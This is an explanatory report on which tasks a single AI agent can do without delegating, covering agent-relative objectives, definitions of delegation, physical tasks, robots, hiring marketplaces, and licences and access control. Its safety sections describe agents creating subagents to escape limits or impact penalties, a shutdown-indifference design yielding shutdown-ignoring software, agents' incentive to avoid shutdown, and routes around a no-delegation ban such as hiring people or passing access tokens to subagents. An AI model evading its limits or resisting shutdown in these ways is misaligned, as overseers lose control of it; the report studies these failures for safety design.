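# Which Tasks a Single AI Agent Can Do Well Without Delegating

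## What it means for an AI agent to do a task itself

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and sees the result before choosing the next. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. Suppose a principal wants a report on the market for heat pumps. The agent's objective could be "the report gets written" or "I write the report". These often lead to the same behaviour, but they can lead to different behaviour when someone else could write the report faster or better. An agent that aims only at a finished report then has a reason to bring in a second agent, a copy of itself or a freelance analyst. An agent that aims to write the report itself has no such reason, because someone else's report would not meet its objective.

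An agent delegates when it gets a person, another agent or a copy of itself to decide how to do part of its task and carry it out. A non-delegating agent does every part of its task itself, though it may use tools. One idea for making AI safer is to build agents that don't delegate. How much this would limit their usefulness depends on which tasks they could still do competitively, meaning well, cheaply and quickly enough that a buyer would not prefer a system that delegates. That depends in turn on what counts as an agent doing a task itself, which is not obvious.

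### Agent-neutral and agent-relative aims

Moral philosophers already have a vocabulary for the contrast. Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, traces it to a 1970 book by Thomas Nagel and to Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in 1984. Ridge's example is a phone call that would cheer up a friend. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, then calling an equally grateful stranger is just as good, and the reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that the person is the caller's own friend, the reason is agent-relative. Nagel's test is whether the general principle behind the reason has to mention whoever has the reason. For the report, the two principles are:

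- For any agent *p* and action *A*: if *A* will result in a written report, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any agent *p* and action *A*: if *A* will result in *p* writing the report, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The only difference is the extra *p* in the condition. Parfit made the same point by saying that an agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims.

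This distinction matters when an agent copies itself. If its aim is that the report gets written, the copy is an ally, since both work towards the same report. If its aim is "I write the report", the copy's "I" refers to the copy, which makes it closer to a rival. This assumes that "I" means the one running agent. If the designers let it mean the underlying model, every copy's work counts as the agent's own, and the aim no longer stops the agent from handing the task to copies. An aim is also not benign just because it is agent-relative; Ridge's standard example of an agent-relative theory is egoism.

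### What the agent-relative aim buys

Helpers, money and influence over other people are useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable agent has some reason to acquire them. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that nearly any AI would benefit from making subagents, which are agents it starts to do part of its task, with the same motivation as its own. He worried mainly that turning off the original agent would achieve little once its subagents were at work. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) accepts that a wide range of goals produce sub-goals of this kind but holds that some do not. The goal "I write the report" may be an exception, at least for recruiting, because an agent that cannot count analysts' work toward its goal has no use for money to pay them.

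Using a single agent also has a practical advantage, which is that there is only one record to read. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes what can go wrong as a task passes from a user to a supervising agent and on to subagents, tools or outside services. At each step, context may be compressed or a permission misinterpreted, and it becomes harder to reconstruct afterwards who was responsible.

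Aiming to do a task itself removes one of an agent's reasons for gathering help and resources, but not others. An agent that must write a report itself still benefits from more computing power for its own use and from not being interrupted. It may also have a stronger reason to avoid being shut down, because a replacement could not achieve its aim by finishing the report. It could also recruit people for supporting jobs, such as keeping its server running, while writing every word itself. A designer who wants an agent that recruits nobody would have to make the objective cover this support work, and would still need a separate way to address the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown.

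### The successor objection

The standing objection is that a capable agent will find a way around the wording. The classic treatment is *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off, and they require that any new agents it creates be corrigible too. They reject the obvious approach of subtracting points for each forbidden act, such as building an agent without a shutdown button, and compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The penalty leaves the original incentive in place and gives the agent another one, to search for acts that fall just outside the forbidden category.

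Adding a ban on subagents to the goal "the report gets written" restricts the agent without changing what it is aiming at. The goal "I write the report" seems better because it does change the aim. But Soares and colleagues examined a more careful design that also works on the agent's aims, and it fails when the agent creates successors.

In that design the agent scores its normal work by a function *U*<sub>N</sub>, and its conduct after someone presses the shutdown button by *U*<sub>S</sub>. To make the agent indifferent to the button, the designers add a correction to *U*<sub>S</sub> for each action *a*:

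*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Suppose it writes control software for heavy machinery. Software that ignores the shutdown command scores 100 on normal work, and software that obeys it scores 99 because it takes slightly longer to write. On *U*<sub>S</sub>, the disobedient software scores −1,000 and the obedient software scores 0. If someone presses the button, the disobedient option totals −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 and the obedient one 0 + 99 = 99. The correction cancels the entire loss, so the agent writes the disobedient software. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the advantage on normal work and however large the harm. The agent will still shut itself down when told to, but it has no reason to put any effort into making the machines do the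 same.

Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, collected simpler cases. An AI told to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles can use them to create a subagent that pursues the goal without the limit. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a grid world in which a robot is penalized for gaining power to reach a red button. The robot builds a second robot, which takes the short route near the button. The first robot incurs no penalty, because the penalty measures only its own power.

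In both of Armstrong's cases, the goal is agent-neutral, meaning that anyone's success will do, and only the limit refers to the agent. A helper free of the limit is therefore useful to the agent. The goal "I write the report" refers to the agent itself, so a report written by a helper doesn't count. This wording stops the agent from simply handing the task to a helper, but the agent could still evade it indirectly by exploiting what the words mean. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent. He asks whether a corporation is one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he adds that an imperfect definition is simply an excuse to build something that skirts its limits. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he says he feels the problem is unsolvable.

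An agent may also learn something different from what its training was meant to teach. One way a goal can go wrong, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that a system generalises incorrectly from its training examples and goes astray in new situations. For example, an agent trained to write its own reports might only have learned to avoid one particular tool for starting subagents.

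*Corrigibility Transformation* reports little progress on useful corrigible goals since 2015 and proposes a way to construct them. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, and pursues that prediction myopically, without planning for later steps. Goals of this form discourage deliberate self-modification, and they produced corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models that received them in the prompt. An agent can also make a successor by starting a separate helper, and the simplest way to prevent this is to withhold the means. Armstrong's remedies include limiting an AI's possible outputs to a set that cannot create a subagent, and the operator of a present-day agent can leave out the tool that starts one. By the standard of Soares and colleagues, this is still restraint, and a smarter-than-human agent might get around it.

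So the wording alone gives little assurance that a very capable agent would continue to work without delegating. Nobody seems to have directly studied what such an agent could get done if it did. The nearest recent work, *When to Use Subagents* (2026), examines which tasks suit subagents and which suit a single agent, but it compares architectures and does not examine objectives. Such comparisons show what one agent can do without helpers, but not how an agent would behave after being trained to refuse them. That training might also make it reluctant to use ordinary tools.

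### One loop or several

Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one moment, and it has a maximum length. When a long job fills the context, the agent can do a context reset, in which it writes notes or a summary, clears the rest and continues from what it wrote. A handoff is any transfer of work from one context to another through a summary. A subagent always works in a separate context. A team is two or more agents working on one task, usually a lead agent with subagents.

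Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, needed a sharp line between one agent and a team, because they compared the two on an equal budget, with the same amount of computation for each. Their single-agent system has a "solitary reasoning locus": one instance of a language model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. It remains a single agent when it uses tools, reasons step by step or criticises its own work. They write each turn of the loop as three steps:

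*α*<sub>t</sub> = *π*(*h*<sub>t</sub>),  *o*<sub>t</sub> = *E*(*α*<sub>t</sub>),  *h*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>t</sub>, *α*<sub>t</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>)

The model reads the history so far, *h*, and picks an action, *α*, typically a tool call. The environment, *E*, returns an observation, *o*. The function *f* (unrelated to the correction term above) appends the action and observation to the history, and the loop repeats. Because a single agent has one history, every later decision can draw on all of it. In a team with several histories, members can share what they have learned only after it has been condensed into a message.

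The number of loops determines the number of agents, but delegation involves more than a second loop. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that a delegator splits a task into pieces and also assigns responsibility and authority, and with them accountability for the outcome. They exclude jobs simple enough for a software subroutine, and they include AI agents that delegate to people. An agent that doesn't delegate always takes the first of the four options they describe: do the job alone, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, give it to another agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with.

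### Borderline cases

Many helpers fall somewhere between a subroutine and a hired analyst. *Tackling the subagent problem* offers a thought experiment that helps place them. An AI named Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy will be asleep when the right door is announced, so it programs a simple robot to act in its place. A robot that picks at random succeeds one time in a hundred, while one that listens to the announcement and uses it succeeds every time. The difference between those success rates measures how much deciding the robot does. Armstrong extends the scale by adding human guards whom the robot must kill or persuade, and he expects the idea to fail as a formal definition unless something is added. It still serves as a rough test of whether a helper takes in information and settles something that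 the agent left open.

Whether an agent does a task itself is a matter of degree, so delegation can be defined leniently or strictly. Under the lenient definition, an agent delegates when a person, or a system that runs its own loop, takes over part of the task. Under the strict definition, it delegates whenever anything outside its single unbroken context decides something that is part of the task.

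| Case | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Running code it wrote | Own work | Own work |
| Calling a search engine | Own work | Own work |
| Resetting its own context | Own work | Delegating |
| Sampling several answers from itself | Own work | Delegating |
| Calling another model as a tool | Own work, for one bounded question | Delegating |
| Starting a copy | Delegating | Delegating |
| Hiring a person | Delegating | Delegating |
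| Buying a finished product | Own work, if it was already on sale | Delegating, if it supplies part of the task |
| Handing a step back | Not delegating | Not delegating |

An agent that writes and runs a script is doing the task itself, because it made every decision in the script when it wrote it. A script that starts another model falls under whichever later row fits. The strict definition also allows search engines, which is a concession because a ranking algorithm judges relevance. But an agent that could not look anything up would be nearly useless, and it can read and reject the results. If the search engine returns an answer written by a language model, the agent has called another model.

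Whether an agent that resets its context is still doing the task itself depends on whether the definition requires a continuous loop or continuous memory. The loop appears unbroken, since the model and the task stay the same and only one context is active at a time. But the new context contains only the notes from before the reset, much as a subagent's context contains only its instructions. The strict definition requires continuous memory.

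Sampling is hard to classify for a different reason. An agent can answer one question eight times and keep the most common answer. Kim and colleagues class this technique, known as self-consistency, as a single-agent strategy, but it resembles one of their four team designs, in which agents work in isolation and pool their outputs. Under the lenient definition, eight drafts of a paragraph still count as one agent's work, but runs that each take actions, such as searching the web and editing files, count as separate copies of the agent.

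Tomašev and colleagues use the word "delegation" even for handing work to a specialist model without any notable agency, and the strict definition follows them. Under the lenient definition, an agent that sends a recording to a transcription model and continues when the text comes back is still doing the task itself. But a script that chains fifty model calls, each feeding the next, is in effect a subagent. The lenient definition therefore counts calls to another model as tool use only if each answer returns to the agent before anything further happens.

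According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, a copy of an agent can be an ordinary subagent, which starts fresh, or a "fork", which inherits everything in the parent's context. A fork is closer to being the agent itself, but only up to the split. The parent and the fork then make decisions in separate loops, which both definitions treat as delegation. This has become routine enough in Claude Code that by default the model can start a fork on its own, and up to twenty subagents can run at once.

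An agent that persuades a stranger to do a step of the task is delegating, even if it pays them nothing. Under the lenient definition, the agent may buy a market study that was on sale before the principal asked for anything and use it as it would a library book, because this involves nobody else in the task. Commissioning a new study is delegating, because the agent is hiring someone to write it. The strict definition also rules out the ready-made study if the principal asked for that analysis. No definition allows an agent to buy a complete report and claim to have written it.

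Handing back means returning an unfinished step to the principal without recruiting anyone to do it. The agent reports what is missing, and the principal decides who, if anyone, supplies it. An agent that returned nine out of ten steps with detailed orders would be delegating, because it would be using its principal as a helper.

The rest of this report uses the lenient definition by default. It keeps to the original worry about additional decision-makers at work in the world, and it permits most of what a single commercial agent ordinarily does. The strict definition changes the result for tasks that are too long for one context, that rely on many attempts for quality, or that include a step the agent's own model cannot perform, such as transcription. It also matters when ready-made material would supply part of what the principal ordered.

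### Four checks and four verdicts

Sorting a task means running four checks and then giving a verdict. The two yes-or-no checks come first, because skill and computation cannot make up for the lack of a body or a required signature. The other two checks are matters of degree.

- Physical presence (yes or no): does any step need a body on the spot?
- Authority (yes or no): does any step need a licence, signature or access that someone else holds and the principal has not granted?
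- Context (degree): how much must the agent take into account at once, and how much would handoffs lose?
- Parallel breadth (degree): how much would the task gain from many lines of work at the same time?
- Verdict: *keep*, if the agent can do the whole task competitively; *keep at a cost*, if it can do the task but more slowly, expensively or roughly than a delegating system; *prepare and hand back*, if it can do everything except a step that it must return to the principal; *give up*, if what remains for it is not worth a buyer's while.

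## Tasks that need physical presence

A task needs physical presence if any step requires touching, moving or inspecting something, or being at a particular place. An agent that runs on a server then has to find a machine to do that step, hand the step back or give up the task. Which of these makes sense depends on why the task needs physical presence.

Repairing a boiler, bathing a patient and cooking a meal consist mainly of physical manipulation, so an agent that cannot move things can do little of the work. A building inspection needs someone on site to look at the roof and press on the damp plaster, but the reasoning about what they find can happen anywhere. Other tasks need presence for its own sake. Many legal systems require the witnesses to a will to be in the room when its maker signs, and a lonely patient may want company more than practical help. Better robots would help with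 manipulation and sensing, but a robot would still not be a valid witness. A single visit by a home carer can require manipulation, sensing and company.

### The work-from-home measure

Economists have mostly studied the need for physical presence by looking at whole jobs. The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written during the pandemic. It uses O\*NET, a database of almost 1,000 occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. In two O\*NET surveys, workers describe their working conditions and activities, with about 25 people answering for a typical occupation. Dingel and Neiman chose 15 answers that seem to rule out working from home, and classified an occupation as one that can't be done at home if any of them applied.

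Some of the 15 describe working conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day, or the average worker spending most of the time walking or wearing protective equipment. Others describe activities that workers rate as very important, such as handling objects, repairing machinery, inspecting structures or dealing directly with the public. One, using email less than once a month, is only indirectly physical.

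After adding employment and pay statistics, Dingel and Neiman concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs account for 46% of all wages. The share of jobs that people could do from home is 100% for computer and mathematical jobs, 97% for legal jobs, 61% for architecture and engineering, 5% for healthcare practitioners and zero for construction.

These figures are only a rough guide to which jobs need no body, because a person working at home can still taste a recipe or open a parcel of samples. The survey answers also miss some obviously physical work. The survey rule classifies photographers, couriers, childcare workers and preschool teachers as able to work from home, but Dingel and Neiman classified them all as unable to when they rated the occupations themselves as a check. The rule also wrongly excludes telephone operators, travel agents and tax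 examiners, although they do much of their work by phone or on a screen.

The rule excludes 8.6% of jobs only because they involve dealing with the public. An agent can deal with the public by phone or chat, so some of these exclusions are wrong here. Dropping the condition would raise the included share to about 46% of jobs and 52% of wages, though it would probably also include some jobs that require standing behind a counter. Inspection is very important in 11% of jobs but is almost never the only reason a job is excluded, so a perfect remote camera would add few whole jobs to the total.

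The larger problem is counting whole jobs, because an agent can do part of a job that a person could never do from home. A nurse's job rightly fails the test, for example, but checking a medication list and writing up notes don't require physical presence.

### Estimates by task

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers about 900 US occupations and 19,000 tasks, weighted by working time and employment. Physical tasks take up 46% of working hours, according to a Korean news report on the study by 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. The remaining 54% of hours go to non-physical tasks. That share is well above the 37% of jobs that pass Dingel and Neiman's test, and part of the difference must be desk work within jobs that fail it.

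Some of that 54% still needs a person. Anthropic estimates that robots can do tasks that make up 34% of working hours, and that robots and language models together can do about 80%. At most 12 points of the remaining 20% can be physical work, so at least 8 points must be non-physical, presumably the "highly interpersonal" work that the study mentions.

Most other recent estimates concern exposure to AI, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Fortune (2026) reported in March on Anthropic research in which 30% of workers had no exposure at all, among them cooks, mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers. The research combined what models could do in theory with what people actually use them for, so the 30% is not an exact count of jobs that need a body. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson also point out in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) that measures of exposure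 to language models largely leave out physical tasks by design. The low scores these measures give physical jobs are therefore partly an assumption. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that current technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, but that total combines physical with non-physical work.

Task descriptions can mislead because they don't always mention the physical part of the work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) sensibly ranks riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters as the least exposed. But it also ranks pharmacy technicians, who handle medicines, among the five most exposed occupations, which its author suspects is a classification error. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) warns that a task can read as suitable for AI but depend on physical access in practice. To address this, it attaches six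 facts about each occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face, to every task in that occupation. But none of the six directly records whether someone has to be on site, and a surveyor's report writing would get the same values as the site visit. For a single task, it is safer to list the steps and work out what each one requires.

### Ways around the limit

An agent without a body can still get a physical step done in several ways. Under the lenient definition, they come out as follows.

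| How the step gets done | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Reading a camera or sensor already on site | Own work |
| Steering a robot or drone step by step | Own work |
| Running a laboratory machine from the agent's own protocol | Own work |
| Giving a robot a goal and letting its software plan | Delegating |
| Ordering an experiment from a laboratory's staff | Delegating |
| Paying a person to go | Delegating |
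| Asking the principal to arrange a visit | Handing back |

Whether using a robot counts as delegation depends on whether the agent or the robot decides how to do the task. The robot is a tool if the agent chooses each short action and sees the result before choosing the next. This is true even if software keeps the robot upright while it walks, because that software doesn't decide how to do the task. If the agent tells the robot to tidy the kitchen and the robot's own model works out how, the agent has delegated part of the task to a system with its own loop.

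The restriction on delegating matters here because the leading companies now run their robots on large AI models. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. As with any other model, an agent can call one as a tool for a bounded action, such as grasping a handle, but it cannot hand over an entire job in the kitchen.

In Anthropic's Project Fetch, Claude models operating a robot dog struggled to move a beach ball precisely. In separate Anthropic tests, language models supervised a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot. The pair did worse than the robot model alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. Those supervisors also improved results on tasks the robot model could not do by itself. If the same holds for an agent that directs a robot one action at a time, it would do slightly worse than the robot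 model alone on familiar movements and better on unfamiliar ones.

Laboratory machines are easier to classify as tools. An agent that writes a protocol, sends it to a pipetting machine and reads the measurements has made every decision, just as it has when it runs its own script. If the laboratory's software chooses the next experiment, the agent has delegated that choice. Someone usually has to load samples and clear jams. If the principal's own technicians do this as part of their normal duties, the principal has supplied the labour and the agent has recruited nobody. An agent that pays an outside laboratory to carry out an experiment by hand has commissioned the work.

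### What robots can do now

Of the three needs, sensing on site is the one machines are closest to meeting. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots task by task in February 2026 and found that autonomous machines already inspected remote infrastructure with high reliability, delivered food in several cities, and carried goods around warehouses.

Manipulation was much less advanced. It worked commercially where the surroundings were stable and the task was simple. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows warehouse items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it cannot handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes on its own, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Outside such settings, performance dropped quickly. One robot took about five times as long as a person to turn a key in a lock,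 and there was no evidence that it could manage a different lock. In the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, the robot handled one type of plank and a person put in all the screws.

Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck, and there has been progress on it since. In September the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only fully finished tasks counted. A version that had not learned from Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The improvement is large, but few people would pay for a helper that fails almost half the time. In the same month, *General-purpose home robots face sensing test* (Liao, 2026) described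 the market for such robots as still at an early stage. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) is more optimistic, and suggests that humanoids may be used in homes first.

Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, but most of those tasks are feasible only in limited settings. The study counts a task even if a robot can do it only on an assembly line designed for robots. It also defines robots broadly, including automated car washes and warehouse arms but not surgical systems that a doctor steers (InternetUA, *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США*, 2026). Much of this machinery runs by itself and would gain little from having an agent in charge.

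Price is another obstacle. Anthropic estimates that robots can compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, including packing. A robot can weld, but 최 reports that automating a welder's whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, it will take about 40 years for robots to become competitive on 10% of tasks.

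That projection could easily be too slow, because it extrapolates from the price of robots. Sartor and colleagues count installation, integration and programming skill among the main barriers to using robots, and more general robot models promise to lower all three. They also estimate where robots might eventually matter. They list 16 robot capabilities and use a language model to score how closely each relates to 52 human abilities in O\*NET. Adding up the scores for an ability *a* gives *R*<sub>a</sub>, and the exposure of an occupation is a weighted average:

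exposure = Σ<sub>a</sub> *R*<sub>a</sub>*w*<sub>a</sub> / Σ<sub>a</sub> *w*<sub>a</sub>

The weight *w*<sub>a</sub> reflects how important the ability is in that occupation and how much of it the work demands. Pile-driver operators and sewing machine operators rank highest, and telemarketers rank near the bottom. The index measures only how well the abilities a job requires match what robot makers are working on. It leaves out cost, regulation and the limits of current hardware, so Sartor and colleagues call it an upper bound.

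For now, an agent that can't delegate can sometimes use a machine to look at something but can seldom use one to repair it. An agent that can delegate faces the same prices and clumsy hardware, but it can hand a robot a whole job. This advantage will grow as robots get better at working alone.

### Paying a person to go

A delegating agent can also hire a human. RentAHuman, a marketplace for this, launched in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes RentAHuman as a service that agents can use through an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The service holds payments in escrow. Within two weeks of launching, it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries.

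By December, RentAHuman advertised over 787,000 profiles and offered to send someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists other errands there, including tasting a food product, attending a meeting and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti, and calls the platform's operation and funding opaque. The profile counts measure sign-ups, and the number of people who have done a job may be very different.

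All of these errands are delegation, but the hired person's discretion varies, from very little when photographing a particular shopfront to most of the assessment when judging a school. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also describes such hiring as delegation, drawing on agency law, which governs how one party acts for another. The user delegates to the AI agent, which delegates to the person it hires.

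The marketplace makes a ban on delegation harder to enforce because an agent hires a person much as it runs a web search, by calling a tool and later receiving a result. If an operator removed only the tool for starting subagents, the agent could still hire people. The operator would also have to block hiring services, and possibly payments in general, because an agent can find people on older freelance sites such as Upwork.

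### A building survey

Suppose a couple asks a non-delegating agent to survey a house they want to buy. The agent can read the floor plan, planning records, flood maps and any earlier surveys, then list what it still needs to know. The list might include the condition of both sides of the roof, moisture readings from the north wall and whether the bedroom doors stick. The agent gives the couple the list and leaves the visit to them, so the verdict for this task is *prepare and hand back*. After the couple or someone they send has visited the house, the agent uses the photographs and readings to assess the defects, estimate the repairs and write the report.

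A delegating agent could not see the house either, but it could book someone to visit, which would save the couple some phone calls. That is worth almost nothing to a surveying firm that already employs people to make visits, but it may be most of what a buyer living abroad is paying for if they want the whole matter taken care of.

Splitting the work also lowers its quality. A surveyor who notices a crack can go upstairs to see whether it continues, whereas an agent working from photographs may have to ask for a second visit. If the couple sends a qualified surveyor, that person could also write the report, leaving the agent with background research and estimating repair costs. The verdict moves closer to *give up* as the visit requires more judgement.

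If the agent wrongly treats the survey as desk work, the report may look complete. But the agent might call the roof tiles sound when nobody has looked at them, describe the garden from a street photograph taken before an extension covered it, or list defects so typical of the building's age that they could apply to any house on the street. The couple can catch most of these errors by asking who or what made each observation, and when. An agent can make that easy by recording the source and date beside each one and leaving a visible gap where it has none.

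The opposite mistake is to treat a desk task as physical. The agent might send its principal to an office to consult a register that is available online, or hand back an interview it could have done by phone. This does less harm than inventing an observation, but a principal who keeps getting unnecessary errands will soon prefer a system that delegates.

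## Tasks that need a licence, signature or access held by someone else

The couple buying the house will probably need a mortgage. Many lenders accept valuations only from surveyors on an approved list, so the lender may reject one written by the couple's AI agent, even if the agent has every photograph and measurement it needs and writes a better valuation than most surveyors would.

The second check asks whether any step of a task counts only if a particular person or body does it, or requires access that the agent lacks. There are four common reasons why a step might fail this check:

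- Account access: the step happens behind a login, and the agent has no password or other credential for it.
- Legal authority: the law reserves the step for someone with a licence, or for someone with the power to sign on behalf of a company.
- Personal standing: the step consists of a particular person speaking for themselves, as when a witness gives evidence under oath.
- Independence: a rule requires a second party who did not do the original work, as in an audit, the dual approval of payments or peer review.

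A more capable agent can sometimes work around a missing login, for example by finding the same figures in a public register. But greater capability doesn't give an agent a medical licence, make it a witness to an accident it didn't see, or make it an independent reviewer of its own work.

### Who delegates to whom

A principal who lets an agent into an account is delegating to the agent. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, for example, describes Utah's current trial of AI prescription renewals as "safely delegating these repetitive tasks to AI". The agent doesn't have to delegate in turn, so a non-delegating agent can accept as much authority as its principal wants to give it.

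The agent may not recruit someone who has the authority it lacks, for instance by paying an online notary or booking a doctor to sign a form.

An agent isn't delegating when it applies to a public body. If its task is to apply for a building permit, the decision isn't part of the task, and the planning officer who makes it works for the council. Seeking approval inside the principal's own organisation isn't delegation either, provided the principal arranged it. For example, if a company has already told its finance director to approve payments that appear in a queue, an agent can add a payment to the queue without delegating.

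### How a principal grants and revokes access

Suppose a small company wants an agent to prepare its supplier payments. The company could give the agent its bank password, but then the agent could do anything the company can do, and the bank could not tell the two apart. The company could stop the agent only by changing the password. OAuth 2.0, a standard that most large online services support, avoids this by giving the agent an access token. This is a string of characters that works as a temporary pass, and it has nothing to do with the tokens in which models read text. The process has six steps:

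1. The agent's operator registers the agent with the bank, which gives it an identifier of its own.
2. The agent sends the company's manager to the bank's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. Here they are reading statements and drafting payments.
3. The manager logs in on the bank's page, so the agent never sees the password, and approves the request.
4. The bank returns a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token that lasts perhaps an hour. The bank may add a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens without asking the manager again.
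5. The agent attaches the access token to each request, and the bank checks that the token is valid and covers the action. An attempt to send a payment fails, because the manager approved only drafting.
6. To end the arrangement, the manager withdraws approval in the bank's settings, and the refresh token stops working. At some services an existing access token still works until it expires, which is a reason to keep its life short.

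The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach their tools, has used OAuth for authorisation since 2025. It also requires a server to reject any token issued for a different service.

OAuth scopes are often coarse. Permission to read email usually covers the whole mailbox, and permission to draft payments may allow a thousand drafts, so the operator has to add finer limits. OAuth also does little to show that only one agent is using the access. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, so a bank would not notice if the agent passed its token to a subagent. Some services issue tokens that work only with a secret key on the agent's machine, but a subagent on the same machine could use the key too.

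In a team, the lead agent has to pass some of its authority to subagents. An OAuth extension called token exchange can record this chain of delegation, but each added step is another chance to give a subagent more authority than it needs.

### When the website objects

An agent can use OAuth only on websites that offer it. On other sites, it can act through its principal's browser, in an account the principal has already logged in to. If the website's owner objects, it is unclear whether the principal's permission is enough.

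The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon sued, alleging that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by continuing after Amazon had told it to stop. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the court held that a platform could revoke access that its users had shared with another company.

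The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court read "access" in the act to mean entering a computer, and "whoever" to mean a person, not software. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. The judges also considered that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, so Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

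Amazon asked the court to reconsider its August ruling. A software trade association supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, as MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

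The ruling concerns only a preliminary order, so the case continues. It covers only the federal act and a similar California one, and Amazon could still win on other grounds, such as breach of its terms of service. Cooley also notes that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates with the website directly. Many commercial agents run on their provider's servers and communicate with websites directly.

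A non-delegating agent is at no disadvantage here, because websites raise the same objections to a team. Subagents that open their own connections from a provider's servers would also fit the ruling less well than one agent working through its principal's browser.

### Contracts, signatures and oaths

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the appeals court treated the user, not the AI tool, as the one who accessed Amazon. American contract law takes a similar approach. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under both laws, the principal is the party to the contract,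 so an agent that orders printer paper needs its principal's permission to buy but no legal standing of its own.

Many signatures express consent, which a principal can give in advance, for example by telling the agent to accept any supplier's standard terms for orders below a certain amount. Others certify that a particular person has done something. The chief executive of a company listed in the US must certify that they have reviewed its annual report. An engineer's seal on a drawing usually means that the engineer prepared the design or supervised it. An agent with a copy of the signature or seal could add it to the document, but the statement would be false if that person had not done the work.

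Oaths are even more restrictive. An agent can interview a witness and draft their statement, but the witness has to read it and swear that it is true. Allowing the witness to swear by video would remove the need to attend in person, but they would still have to take the oath themselves.

### How many workers hold a licence

The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a licence as a credential from a government agency that gives its holder legal authority to work in an occupation. A certification comes from a non-governmental body and shows only skill or knowledge. In the United States, 21.6% of employed people held a licence in 2024, according to the Bureau's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2024 annual averages*. Another Bureau table gives 35.3 million licence holders among 163.5 million employed people.

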